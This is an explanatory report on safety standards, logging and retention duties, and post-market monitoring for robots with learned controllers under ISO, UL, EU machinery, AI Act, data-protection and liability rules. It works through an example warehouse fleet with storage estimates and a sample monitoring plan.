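This procedure works best when the arm repeats the same path, because the integrator can list the likely contacts. A learned policy works out a new path for every item, so the list is never complete. A force limit in the joints still applies whatever the policy commands, but pressure is harder to control because it also depends on what the gripper is holding. At the same force, the corner of a carton does much more harm than its flat side, and a warehouse robot may handle thousands of different products.

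Both parts of ISO 10218 now also cover cybersecurity to the extent that it affects safety. This requirement matters more for version C of the fleet than for a scripted arm on a closed network, because an attacker might use the connection that delivers new weights each month.

### Performance levels and neural networks

The performance levels in ISO 10218 come from ISO 13849, a standard on the safety-related parts of machine control systems. Each level from a to e corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that would stop a safety function from working if somebody needed it. At level d the rate is at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the example fleet, which runs 800,000 robot-hours a year, a safety function at level d would fail dangerously between 0.08 and 0.8 times a year across all 200 robots. Most such failures injure nobody because nobody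 is in the way at the time.

Engineers estimate the rate from the expected life of the components, and lower the estimate for redundancy and for faults that the system detects itself. Universal Robots' safety functions, for instance, are certified to level d with a "category 3" design, in which a single fault must not disable the function.

This method suits hardware because parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. A neural network with frozen weights does not wear out, but if it overlooks a worker crouching behind a pallet, it will do so again whenever it receives the same image. The hourly rate of such failures depends on how often people crouch there, so the same detector could meet level d in one warehouse and fall far short in another.

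Redundancy also helps less with neural networks than with relays, two of which seldom fail in the same hour. Two copies of a network fail on the same image, and two different networks trained on similar images often make the same mistake.

The required failure rate is also hard to meet. If people enter a robot's stopping zone ten times an hour, the detector must miss fewer than one entry in 10 million to stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. A detector that caught 99.9% of entries would miss one every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times too many. The camera takes several images as a person walks in, but images a tenth of a second apart look much alike, so a detector that misses the person in the first may well miss them in the rest.

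ISO 13849 addresses software mistakes through the development process, with written specifications, reviews and tests, and does not assign them a failure rate. Engineers can apply that process to the program that runs a neural network, but they cannot specify which combinations of pixels show a person, which is why they train a network to recognize one.

Buyers should therefore ask what a stated performance level covers. A supplier could truthfully state that a detector's camera and processor reach level d without knowing how often the network fails to detect people. Estimating that rate requires evidence about the network's errors, and measuring rates this low requires a very large amount of operating data.

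### Checks once the robot is at work

Part 2 of ISO 10218 nominally covers operation and maintenance as well as design. Much of its material on operation and maintenance is a list of topics for the instruction handbook, including maintenance, emergencies and remote interventions. Neither part has a heading on event logs, monitoring robots in the field or machine learning. Either part could mention these topics under another heading, but ISO's lists of the main changes in 2025 don't include any of them.

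The third part of the American standard comes closest to setting duties after the sale. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that A3 wrote it because the ISO standards do not cover users' responsibilities in detail. It covers operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices, since many risks appear only when someone rearranges or maintains an installation. A3's predecessor, RIA (2019), had already published a technical report for users with chapters on training and modifying equipment.

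OSHA's manual describes the checks in more detail, although it relies on the 2012 edition of R15.06. The employer should periodically test whether the conditions of use still match those of the original installation, and should recheck the stopping performance, the safety distances and the settings of the safety functions. A quicker way to check the settings is to compare their checksum, a short code calculated from the stored values, with the one from the last inspection. If the code is different, a setting has changed. The manual also recommends keeping records of the tests and their results.

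These checks work well for version A, where a certified scanner protects people. Someone can measure how quickly the arm stops and confirm that nobody has altered the scanner's zones. For version B, the maker could also calculate a checksum for the detector's weights, which would reliably show whether the model had changed since last year. But if the warehouse had switched to dark uniforms and the detector missed people more often as a result, the settings would still pass inspection.

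The manual also advises reviewing the risk assessment whenever the robot application changes, and since 2025 ISO has counted the task program as part of the application. If a retrained policy counts as a new task program, version C needs twelve reviews a year. The manual recommends separate assessments for identical robots that handle different parts, because their movements will differ. It describes a robot's movements as predictable while the item and the surroundings stay the same, which is true of a scripted arm. In a picking warehouse, the item changes every two minutes at the example fleet's pace, and a learned controller's movements change with it.

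These checks produce test records, which document how the robot performed on the day of the inspection and leave out, for example, a near miss three weeks earlier. The records belong to the employer. The published descriptions of R15.06 Part 3 do not mention any duty to share findings with the manufacturer, so an American manufacturer that wants to learn from the records needs a contract, much as a European one does where Article 26 of the AI Act does not apply.

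### Service and home robots

UL 3300 covers robots that work around the public, for example in shops and hotels. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) excludes purely industrial robots and material-handling robots in restricted areas, so versions A to C of the fleet fall outside the standard's scope. It also excludes robots that other product standards cover, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

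A home robot that folds laundry could fall within the scope of UL 3300. UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, offers certification to UL 3300 and ISO 13482 and includes household robots and humanoids among the products it handles (*Consumer and Commercial Robots*). UL 3300 may still change. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) planned to attend a meeting on proposals and feedback (CPSC, *TC 3300 Proposal Review Virtual Meeting*, 2025).

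The organisation that develops the standard summarises its content in UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. Its approach differs a good deal from that of ISO 10218:

| Topic | ISO 10218 (2025) | UL 3300, according to its developer's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of safety functions | Level d or b, depending on the robot's class | No level given |
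| Stopping and distance | Emergency and protective stops; a calculated separation distance | Speed limits, object detection and avoidance, by height and mass |
| Contact | Force and pressure limits as guidance | Arms must not trap a person |
| Vulnerable people | Out of scope: only working adults | Robot must respond appropriately to unexpected behaviour |
| Cybersecurity | Required where it affects safety | Not mentioned |
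| Periodic checks | Maintenance instructions; user duties in the US version | Not mentioned |
| Event records, field monitoring | No heading | Not mentioned |
| Learned control | No heading | Not mentioned |

The rule on vulnerable people is the most relevant one for version D, because a toddler may hang on the arm or put a hand in the gripper. It is also the hardest to verify in advance, because a laboratory can test only the situations its staff think of, and children will do things the staff did not expect. Without records from homes, the maker would learn about these mainly through complaints.

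ISO 13482 covers robots that fetch and carry for people, assist their movements or transport them. Its 2014 edition requires safety functions for stopping, speed, force and sensing the surroundings. It also has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, which was written years before vision-language-action models but describes the typical error of a learned controller fairly well. The standard addresses such decisions through design and testing before the sale, and sets up no programme for collecting records of them afterwards.

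### Work on standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies know about the gap, but ISO's 2021 report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, does not cover safety-related sensors and controls that use AI, the case that matters for version B.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI, classifies AI by its role in the safety function, which ranges from carrying it out to having no effect on it. It also classifies AI by how well existing functional safety standards can deal with the technology. Class I technology can meet those standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find methods to achieve them. No adequate methods are known for Class III. A deep network that detects people would be in Class II at best.

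The report is also useful for version A. It has a category between the two extremes for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often. A picking policy that swings the arm out over the aisle does this, because the scanner has to stop the robot more often. The maker can compare protective stops per thousand picks before and after each retraining. It could get this number from almost any robot with a safety controller, and a sudden rise would be a good reason to look at the new policy before someone gets hurt.

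TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, have been writing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, with requirements, guidance and worked examples. The series was still in draft in 2025.

### How binding the standards are

In the EU, a manufacturer can show that its machine is safe without following a standard. Many still prefer to follow harmonised standards because these give a presumption of conformity. This means an authority must assume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless it has evidence to the contrary.

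An annex in BSI's edition of the European version of ISO 10218-2 matches the standard's clauses to individual legal requirements. The presumption of conformity covers only those requirements, and it applies only while the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The annex refers to the old Machinery Directive, so a maker that plans to sell after the changeover in January 2027 should check for a citation under the Machinery Regulation. Even a new citation would not help much with a learned controller, because the standard has no provisions on self-evolving behaviour and can hardly create a presumption about it.

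The Digital Omnibus adds a temporary rule for high-risk AI as Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation. A high-risk AI system that complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act, or with common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), also receives a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. The rule applies until machinery has its own standards or specifications for high-risk AI.

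It will matter mainly once the delegated acts have added the AI requirements to the regulation, and it does not help with version A, whose policy is not high-risk. The AI Act's standards are also late, which the European Union gives as one reason for the Omnibus. Because those standards must cover recruitment software as well as robots, they are unlikely to specify how many near misses a maker should tolerate from a robot arm.

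In the United States no general rule obliges a maker to follow these standards. OSHA's *Robotics* states that the agency has no specific standard for robots and that industry standards are not OSHA regulations. However, according to OSHA's manual, employers typically write R15.06 into their contract with the integrator and check compliance when the robot arrives. The contract then binds the integrator to the standard. ANSI notes that regulators and auditors use the standard as a reference in inspections. After an accident, lawyers can cite it in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

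OSHA also recognises private laboratories that test products for workplace use, and on 31 December 2025 it added UL 3300 to the list of standards they may test against (Federal Register, 2025). The recognition covers only products for which OSHA already requires outside testing, so it does not oblige anyone to have a service robot certified.

OSHA's robotics page still lists the 2012 edition of R15.06, and the agency's manual for inspectors relies on the same edition. An inspector who used only these two sources would judge a robot controlled by a 2026 vision-language-action model by requirements written when nearly every industrial arm ran scripted programs.

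## What the robot must record and for how long

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires several kinds of record, although the robot standards barely mention event logs. These are design requirements, so a robot sold after the regulation takes effect in January 2027 must be able to make the records from first use. EUROGIP notes that Annex III applies in full even though no harmonised standard under the regulation covers AI yet.

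### Records under the Machinery Regulation

Section 1.1.9 of the annex, on tampering, requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the installed software or its configuration. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in hardware that gives access to software critical for compliance, such as the board that connects the robot to the network. It must identify the software it needs to operate safely and show this information at any time in an easily accessible form. A version number does not reliably identify a neural network, because two different weight files can carry the same number. A checksum of the weights shows which file was installed.

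Section 1.1.9 gives no retention period, but point (f) of section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires a tracing log of interventions, and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after the upload. The clause sets no starting date for an intervention without an upload, such as a technician raising a speed limit. The obvious solution is to count from the day of the change.

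The regulation also does not define "safety software". The 12 picking policies uploaded each year in version C do not ensure a safety function, so point (f) may not cover them. Section 1.1.9 covers them because it applies to any change in the installed software, but it does not say how long the evidence must be kept. A maker can avoid the problem by keeping a record of every upload for five years, which comes to 60 entries.

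The maker should also keep the 60 files of weights. The regulation requires only a log of versions, but a log entry is of little use if the maker has deleted the model it refers to. A model with 3 billion two-byte weights takes up 6 GB, so all 60 need 360 GB. That fits on one ordinary disk, and a single copy is enough for all 200 robots.

The most demanding recording requirement is in a second list in section 1.2.1, which applies only to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year after collection.

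For version B, this duty depends on the same dispute as the outside assessment. The learned person detector is plainly a software-based safety system, but if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, nobody has to record its decisions. The result is odder for version A, because the duty applies to the safety system, which is the scanner. If a frozen picking policy makes the control system self-evolving, the maker would have to keep a year of the scanner's decisions to stop the arm, but would not have to record why the policy swung the arm over the aisle.

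### What "exclusively" rules out

Both the five-year log and the one-year decision data serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity with Annex III after a reasoned request from a national authority. Read literally, this bars every other use. A maker could not search its own data for a safety problem, even if a year of records would show that its detector is slow to detect people in dark uniforms.

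On a narrower reading, the word limits only the duty to record. The law requires recording for this one purpose, and other laws govern what else anyone may do with the data. This fits the rest of the regulation better, since makers must investigate complaints and correct unsafe machines, which they can hardly do without data. But the literal reading also has a sensible purpose, because staff would be much less willing to accept recordings that their employer could use to check on them.

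No court has ruled on this because the requirements do not apply until January 2027. Until one does, a careful maker can store the data twice. A sealed archive would hold what Annex III requires and be opened only when an authority asks for it. A separate operating log, with its own stated purposes, would be used for fault-finding and monitoring. Storing a second copy is cheap for numerical data but not for video.

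### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act has its own logging rules for high-risk systems. Under *Article 12*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically over its whole lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support post-market monitoring and help the organisation using the system monitor its operation. A maker is thus expected to study these logs, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "exclusively".

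Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. For a robot, the maker chooses which events to record.

Under Article 19 of the AI Act, the provider must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Omnibus left this article unchanged. The article applies only to logs under the provider's control, so the provider may have none to keep if a warehouse stores its robots' logs on its own server. The Machinery Regulation has no such exception for decision data.

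The European Union will apply these rules to machinery only through the delegated acts due by August 2028. Article 12's provision on monitoring by the user will be awkward to carry over because it refers to Article 26, which the mandate for those acts omits. The Commission could require logs that help a warehouse operator monitor its robots, but it could not require the operator to read them.

| Record | Source | Retention | Which robots |
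|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions in software, configuration and access hardware | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9 | No period given | All |
| Identity of software needed for safe operation | Annex III, 1.1.9 | Available at all times | All |
| Interventions and uploaded safety software | Annex III, 1.2.1(f) | Five years after upload | All |
| Safety-related decisions | Annex III, 1.2.1, second list, (b) | One year after collection | Those with self-evolving control systems |
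| Automatic event logs | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19, through delegated acts | At least six months | Those with high-risk AI, by August 2028 |

Once the delegated acts apply, the maker of version B might have to keep the detector's decisions for a year and its other event logs for six months. Separating the two sets of records would probably cost more than keeping everything for a year.

### The logging standards

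ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, are meant to fill in the detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that the international standard reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, just as the European one went out for comment. Smith describes the international text as the technical specification and the European one as the link to the AI Act. The European standards body CEN lists mid-2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1 and for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. Neither standard gives a presumption of conformity yet.

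CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that national bodies voted on, allows logging to be continuous, scheduled or triggered by events. Its triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, model drift and human intervention. The maker chooses events according to risk, and records inputs and outputs as often as is technically feasible and necessary to manage that risk. The technical documentation must justify these choices and any storage limits, and specify what happens when the log's memory is full. If a robot makes room by deleting its oldest files, a series of false alarms could erase the record of an earlier injury.

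The draft also acknowledges that developers often cannot know what is worth logging until the system is running. Its European companion, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, therefore has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the framework requires logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Nerve damage from a squeezed wrist may take months to show, so a six-month retention period could be too short.

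CEN's companion draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. The most important example for version B is a robot that fails to stop when a person walks into the stopping zone. The detector cannot log a person it has missed, so recording this event requires a second source of information.

### What counts as a decision

The Machinery Regulation does not explain what a "decision-making process" is. The meaning is clear enough for a conventional safety controller, which cuts the motion because a beam was broken and a rule requires a stop when that happens. A neural network, by contrast, produces a score by multiplying many numbers together, with no intermediate step that corresponds to a reason.

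CEN's companion draft suggests a workable test for traceability under Article 12, which it describes as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or provider should be able to check that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires less than a full replay, in which an investigator feeds the recorded data back into the same model and obtains the same command.

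A maker can log four kinds of data:

| Data | What an investigator learns | Enough for a replay? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: images, robot state, instruction | What the network received | Yes, together with the weights and settings |
| Outputs: motion commands, detections, stops | What the network did | No |
| Internal activations: the values computed inside the network | Intermediate results that are hard to interpret | No, and a replay can recompute them |
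| Monitor scores: a runtime monitor's rating of the situation | When the monitor found something unusual | No |

Activations seem closest to a "process", but they are a poor choice for storage. Suppose a policy splits its images and instruction into 800 pieces and computes 2,048 values for each piece in each of 18 layers, at two bytes a value. One pass through the network produces 59 MB. At one pass every 0.4 seconds for 4,000 hours a year, a robot would produce about 2,100 TB a year. Anyone with the inputs and the weights can recompute the same values later for the few seconds that matter.

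For a faithful replay, the log must include some items that are easy to forget: the random seed, the camera calibration, the software that prepares the images and the exact time of each input. The seed is needed because many VLAs generate a motion by starting from random noise and refining it. Even with all these items, a different processor may round numbers differently, which can change the result when a detector's score was close to its threshold.

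Video compression is a further problem because it discards detail, and a network may respond differently to the compressed image than it did to the original. Storing the network's actual input avoids this and can take less space than ordinary video from the same cameras. If the policy shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, one uncompressed colour image takes about 150 kB, and three cameras at 2.5 images a second produce roughly 16 TB a year. However, an investigator would see less of the surrounding aisle than in ordinary video.

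An investigator who has the recorded inputs and the model's weights can also run experiments. If the detector missed a worker in a dark jacket, the investigator can lighten the jacket in the image and check whether the detector now finds the worker. Such tests are about the closest anyone can get to explaining the miss. They work less well for a whole movement, because once the replayed arm takes a different path, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have captured.

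Inputs, outputs and the model file together are the best candidate for data on a neural network's decision-making process. It is unclear whether the one-year duty covers every input, because the regulation requires data "on" the process but does not explicitly require all such data.

### A log for versions A and B

Each robot in the example fleet works 4,000 hours, or 14.4 million seconds, a year. Suppose it has three cameras, each producing video at 5 Mbit/s, and records 100 four-byte numbers 30 times a second. These numbers could include joint positions, forces, motion commands, the state of the stopping zones and monitor scores.

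- Video: 3 × 5 Mbit/s = 1.875 MB/s, and 1.875 MB/s × 14.4 million seconds = 27 TB per robot-year
- Numbers: 100 × 30 × 4 bytes = 12 kB/s, and 12 kB/s × 14.4 million seconds = 173 GB per robot-year

A fleet of 200 robots would produce 5,400 TB of video and about 35 TB of numerical data a year. Sending all the video off site would require 3 Gbit/s whenever the whole fleet was working. The numerical data is small enough to keep continuously, but the video needs to be kept selectively.

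The usual solution is to record video in a loop, overwriting the oldest footage, and to save a clip when an event triggers it. The clip runs from 20 seconds before the event to 10 seconds after it. Triggers could include a protective stop, an unexpected force, a monitor alarm or a person taking over. Each clip takes 56 MB. A robot that runs 4,000 hours a year with two triggers an hour saves 8,000 clips, or 450 GB, one sixtieth of the full video.

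For version A, the numbers and the clips may be enough, because the certified scanner reports people entering its zones no matter how badly the policy performs. Storing both takes 623 GB a year per robot, or about 125 TB a year for the fleet.

The scheme still loses a lot of information. A task run in the example fleet lasts two minutes, so a 30-second clip leaves out three quarters of it. If the gripper gripped a box badly a minute before dropping it, the clip won't show the cause. Saving the entire run would raise the yearly total for clips from 450 GB to 1.8 TB. If a worker reports a sore wrist three weeks later, there may be no video because no trigger fired. And since every clip shows something unusual, the maker cannot use the clips to work out how often people stand in the same spot and nothing happens.

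In version B, the most important trigger depends on the component under suspicion. If the detector overlooks a person and the arm does not touch them, there is no stop, no contact and no clip. The maker can add three things:

- An independent sensor, such as a simple radar, which saves a clip whenever it registers somebody and the detector does not. It does not need a safety rating for this, because it only records.
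- One random 30-second clip per hour, which adds 225 GB a year.
- A loop long enough to hold the last five working days. At 108 GB a day, it needs 540 GB of disk space, and staff have a week to report a near miss.

Random clips are useful for estimating common behaviour but are unlikely to catch rare errors. They cover 30 seconds of each hour, so any given moment has a 1 in 120 chance of being in one. If the fleet's detectors missed ten people in a year, there would be about an 8% chance that the random clips included any of those misses. Catching rare errors would depend mostly on the independent sensor and the long loop.

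With all of this, version B needs about 1.4 TB per robot, or 278 TB for the fleet, which is roughly a twentieth of the continuous video. If an authority took the strict view that a year of decision data includes every image the detector received, the design would fail the requirement. The maker's best defence would be its written reasons for choosing the triggers, backed by the logging standards once they are final.

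### Workers and bystanders in the recordings

Video that shows a recognisable worker is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and Article 19 of the Act lets data protection rules change the six-month minimum. Numerical records may also be personal data, because comparing a list of protective stops with the shift roster could show which worker kept walking into a particular robot's path.

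The GDPR allows organisations to collect only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as necessary. A legal duty to record strongly justifies collecting the data it covers. The random clips and the five-day loop go beyond that duty, so the maker and the employer would have to show that their interest in safety outweighs the intrusion. Event-triggered logging helps here too, because it discards most images of people doing their jobs.

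Blurring faces is a common compromise, but a detector may respond differently to a blurred person, in which case the replay no longer shows what happened. A maker could keep the original clips encrypted for investigations and give analysts the blurred copies.

The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities may cover the owner of a home robot, but not a company that receives the footage. Keeping the video on the robot unless the owner agrees to send a clip would be much easier to justify, although the maker would then learn less about near misses.

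### Access under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, so in a warehouse it is normally the employer. The maker must give the user, free of charge, the data it holds or can easily obtain, and must pass that data to another company if the user asks. The maker may use non-personal data from the robot only under a contract with the user.

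This right helps connect the robot's data, which one company holds, with knowledge of who was hurt, which another company has. An employer investigating an injury can demand the joint forces and stop times, though the maker can insist on protection for trade secrets. The right covers raw and lightly processed data more clearly than the output of a proprietary monitor, and it cannot recover video that the robot has already overwritten.

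The right gives the maker no reciprocal access to the employer's accident book. An injured worker is usually not the user. They can request their own personal data under the GDPR, but getting technical records will often take a court order.

### The records in a liability case

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes such orders easier to obtain. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. People can claim for injuries and for damage to private property, but not for damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as a warehouse's stock.

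The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

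The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite the disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving it because the case is so technical. A claim about a neural network's behaviour may well qualify.

Recording little in order to have less to disclose is a poor strategy for a maker. Failing to keep a log that Annex III requires is itself a breach, although the maker could argue that a record-keeping rule does not protect anyone from a moving arm. More importantly, the maker may rebut every one of these presumptions, but it needs evidence to do so. If the log shows that the scanner stopped the arm on time and the worker's hand was nowhere near it, the maker may win. Without the log, it may be unable to answer a plausible claim.

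The word "exclusively" also causes a problem here, because a maker could refuse to hand over its one-year archive on the grounds that only an authority may use it. The directive contains no exception for such records, and a court may look unfavorably on a company that withholds the decisive data. Keeping a separate operating log largely avoids this dispute.

The retention periods do not match the time limits for claims. An injured person generally has three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. By the time a claim arrives, a maker that follows the one-year minimum may have deleted everything relevant. Keeping all the data for ten years would be expensive and hard to defend under the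 GDPR, but keeping the data on known incidents would be neither. When somebody reports an injury, the maker should copy the surrounding clips, the numerical log and the exact model file out of the normal deletion cycle before the loop overwrites them.

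## Drawing up a monitoring plan for robots already sold

Logs help only if someone at the manufacturer reads them regularly and can act on what they contain. The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers this work in one short paragraph, Article 10(4).

### What Article 10(4) asks for

The duties to test machines on the market and to keep a register of complaints apply only "when deemed appropriate" and "if necessary". The provision sets no sample size, interval or test method, and a maker that decides against testing does not have to record its reasons. The maker must tell its distributors about any monitoring, but does not have to tell the employers who use the robots.

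In version B, a learned person detector triggers the stop. A maker of this version could test one robot a year on its own premises, keep complaints in a spreadsheet and argue that it had complied. An authority might well disagree, since people's safety depends on the detector, but it would probably object only after an accident.

Testing a sample of robots also suits some faults better than others. If a supplier delivers a bad batch of brakes, testing 20 of the 200 robots has a good chance of finding it. But every robot runs the same frozen detector, so 20 robots in the same hall will all miss the same crouching tester. Lighting, clothing and shelf layout differ from site to site, so the maker learns more about such faults by sampling warehouses than by sampling robots, and Article 10(4) does not prevent this.

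Importers have almost the same duty under Article 13(6). A company that makes an arm for somebody else's robot doesn't have to do the testing or keep the register, so the company that sells the finished robot has to find out whether the arm's brakes wear early.

The regulation treats near misses as useful evidence. When the European Commission decides which machines belong in Annex I, it must consider known accidents and serious "close calls", and member states must send it such data every five years. Yet no provision obliges a maker to record near misses. A maker must correct a machine when it has "reason to believe" that the machine is unsafe, and a maker that does little monitoring has less reason to believe this.

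### What Article 72 adds

Article 72 of the AI Act is much more demanding. Under the amended text on the *Article 72* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, rather than wait for complaints. The data can come from users or other sources, and it must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management and accuracy. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. In version B, that could include a picking policy that swings the arm in front of the detector's camera.

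Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The duty will apply to robot makers only through the delegated acts due by August 2028, and only for high-risk AI.

The AI Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A person detector's performance is nearly the same as its safety, because its purpose is to detect people. But a maker could track a picking policy's successful picks for years without learning that the arm bruises hands. Checking continuing compliance matters more for such a policy, because compliance includes risk management, which concerns harm as well as failed tasks.

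The provider must set out the monitoring in a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before the sale. This timing affects the robot's design. If the plan relies on an independent radar to pick up people the detector misses, the provider must fit the radar before shipping the first robot.

### The template and the quality system

The AI Act originally empowered the Commission to adopt a harmonised template for the plan in a binding act, but the Omnibus removed that power. According to recital 41, common conditions should exist only where strictly necessary, and providers need room to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, eleven months before the machinery rules must apply.

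Robot makers lose little without a common form, because one that covered both recruitment software and robot arms would have suited neither very well. Authorities lose more, because they will find it harder to compare plans that each maker has organised differently. The earlier draft template announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) covers incident reports under Article 73, not the monitoring plan.

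Makers can already use a standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers. Such a system consists of documented procedures and responsibilities, and must include post-market monitoring. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Under the Omnibus's temporary rule on presumptions, it should also help makers of high-risk machinery once the delegated acts apply.

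The public draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows roughly what such a system involves, though details may have changed before publication. It defines quality as compliance with the law, not customer satisfaction, so "the robot stops before anyone comes within the minimum distance" would be a quality objective, while "the robot completes 99.9% of picks" would not. The provider also has to track whether its risk reduction measures work, using indicators and feedback, including feedback from the people affected.

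The standard applies to every sector and concerns the organisation more than the product. A company could follow all the standard's procedures and still sell a detector that fails to detect people in dark uniforms, although the procedures should make it more likely that someone notices the problem.

Small firms may find these duties burdensome. The Omnibus extends a simplified form of the quality system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises. But that relief is in Article 63 of the AI Act, which is not among the provisions that the machinery rules must reflect, so the Commission would have to decide whether to include similar relief in those rules.

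### The parts of a plan

Medical devices offer the closest existing model, because EU law already requires monitoring plans for them. The Medical Device Coordination Group, an EU expert group, expects a plan to specify what the manufacturer monitors, how often and by what methods, with reasons for the choice. It also advises manufacturers to start the plan during product development, according to *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The *Conformity assessment procedures consultation paper* from TGA, the Australian regulator, summarises the EU device rules and adds threshold values, methods for investigating complaints and a way to trace devices that need correction. *MDCG 2025-10*, a guide from the consultancy OpenRegulatory, adds what triggers corrective action and who is responsible for it.

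For a robot, a plan could cover seven points in this order:

1. The questions that monitoring has to answer
2. The data that can answer them
3. Who supplies the data
4. How often somebody reviews it
5. The level at which an alarm goes off
6. Who decides what to do about an alarm
7. What triggers a full investigation

A monitoring plan should start with the questions it needs to answer, because a fleet produces far more data than anyone can study. A maker that starts with the data it already has will probably end up monitoring productivity, such as picks per hour, rather than safety.

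### A plan for version B

Suppose the 200 robots work in 20 warehouses, ten in each, and that four of the warehouses do not allow an outside network connection. The first five points might then look like this:

| Question | Data | Supplier | Review | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the detector miss people? | Clips in which the radar registers someone and the detector does not | Robot | Every working day | One confirmed miss inside the stopping distance |
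| Does the robot stop in time? | Reaction time and braking distance at each stop | Robot | Weekly | Reaction time above 120 milliseconds |
| Did the robot hurt anyone, or nearly do so? | Accident book, near-miss forms | Employer | On arrival | Any injury, or three near misses at one site in 30 days |
| Does the site still match the risk assessment? | Layout, lighting, uniforms, goods | Employer or integrator | Quarterly | Any change outside the assumed conditions |
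| Is the approved software running? | Checksums of weights and safety settings | Robot | Daily | Any mismatch |
| Does the monitoring itself work? | List of robots that sent data | Maker's server | Daily | Two working days without data from a connected robot |

The last row is easy to forget. A robot sends no clips of missed people if its detector is perfect, but also if its radar is broken. The maker can tell these cases apart by having the radar report every person it registers, including those the detector also found.

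Some alarm levels can be calculated from the risk assessment. In the earlier example, the minimum distance between person and robot was 1.19 metres at a reaction time of 100 milliseconds. If the maker sets the robot to begin stopping at 1.30 metres, there is a margin of 110 millimetres. During each extra millisecond of delay, the person walks 1.6 millimetres and the arm moves 1 millimetre, so the margin shrinks by 2.6 millimetres. It runs out at a reaction time of about 142 milliseconds. An alarm at 120 milliseconds goes off when roughly half the margin is left, which gives a technician time to look for the cause. Alarm levels for rates, such as misses per million people, need statistics because small counts vary a lot by chance.

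The maker also has to check that it has enough staff to review the clips. If the radar and the detector disagree once every 100 robot-hours, the fleet produces 8,000 clips a year. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 400 hours, which one person can manage alongside other tasks. If a cheap radar registers swinging packaging as people and the two disagree once an hour, the fleet produces 800,000 clips a year, which take 40,000 hours to review, enough work for more than 20 full-time staff. The maker would then have to buy a better radar or review only a random sample, which would miss some of the real failures.

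The sixth point should name people, with deputies for nights and holidays. The draft standard calls for key contacts and an escalation process for serious incidents, but a monitoring plan needs them for ordinary alarms too. For version B, the named people have three separate decisions to make: whether to dismiss an alarm as false, whether to slow or stop the robots at one site, and whether to stop the whole fleet. With every robot running, customers lose 6,000 task runs for each hour the fleet is stopped, so a safety engineer will be under pressure to wait for more evidence. The plan should let that engineer stop the fleet without approval from the sales department. The maker cannot stop robots remotely at the four offline warehouses, so it needs a named person at each site who can stop them.

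For the seventh point, the draft standard distinguishes single events, several events within a set period, gradual shifts and values outside a tolerance. All four are relevant to version B:

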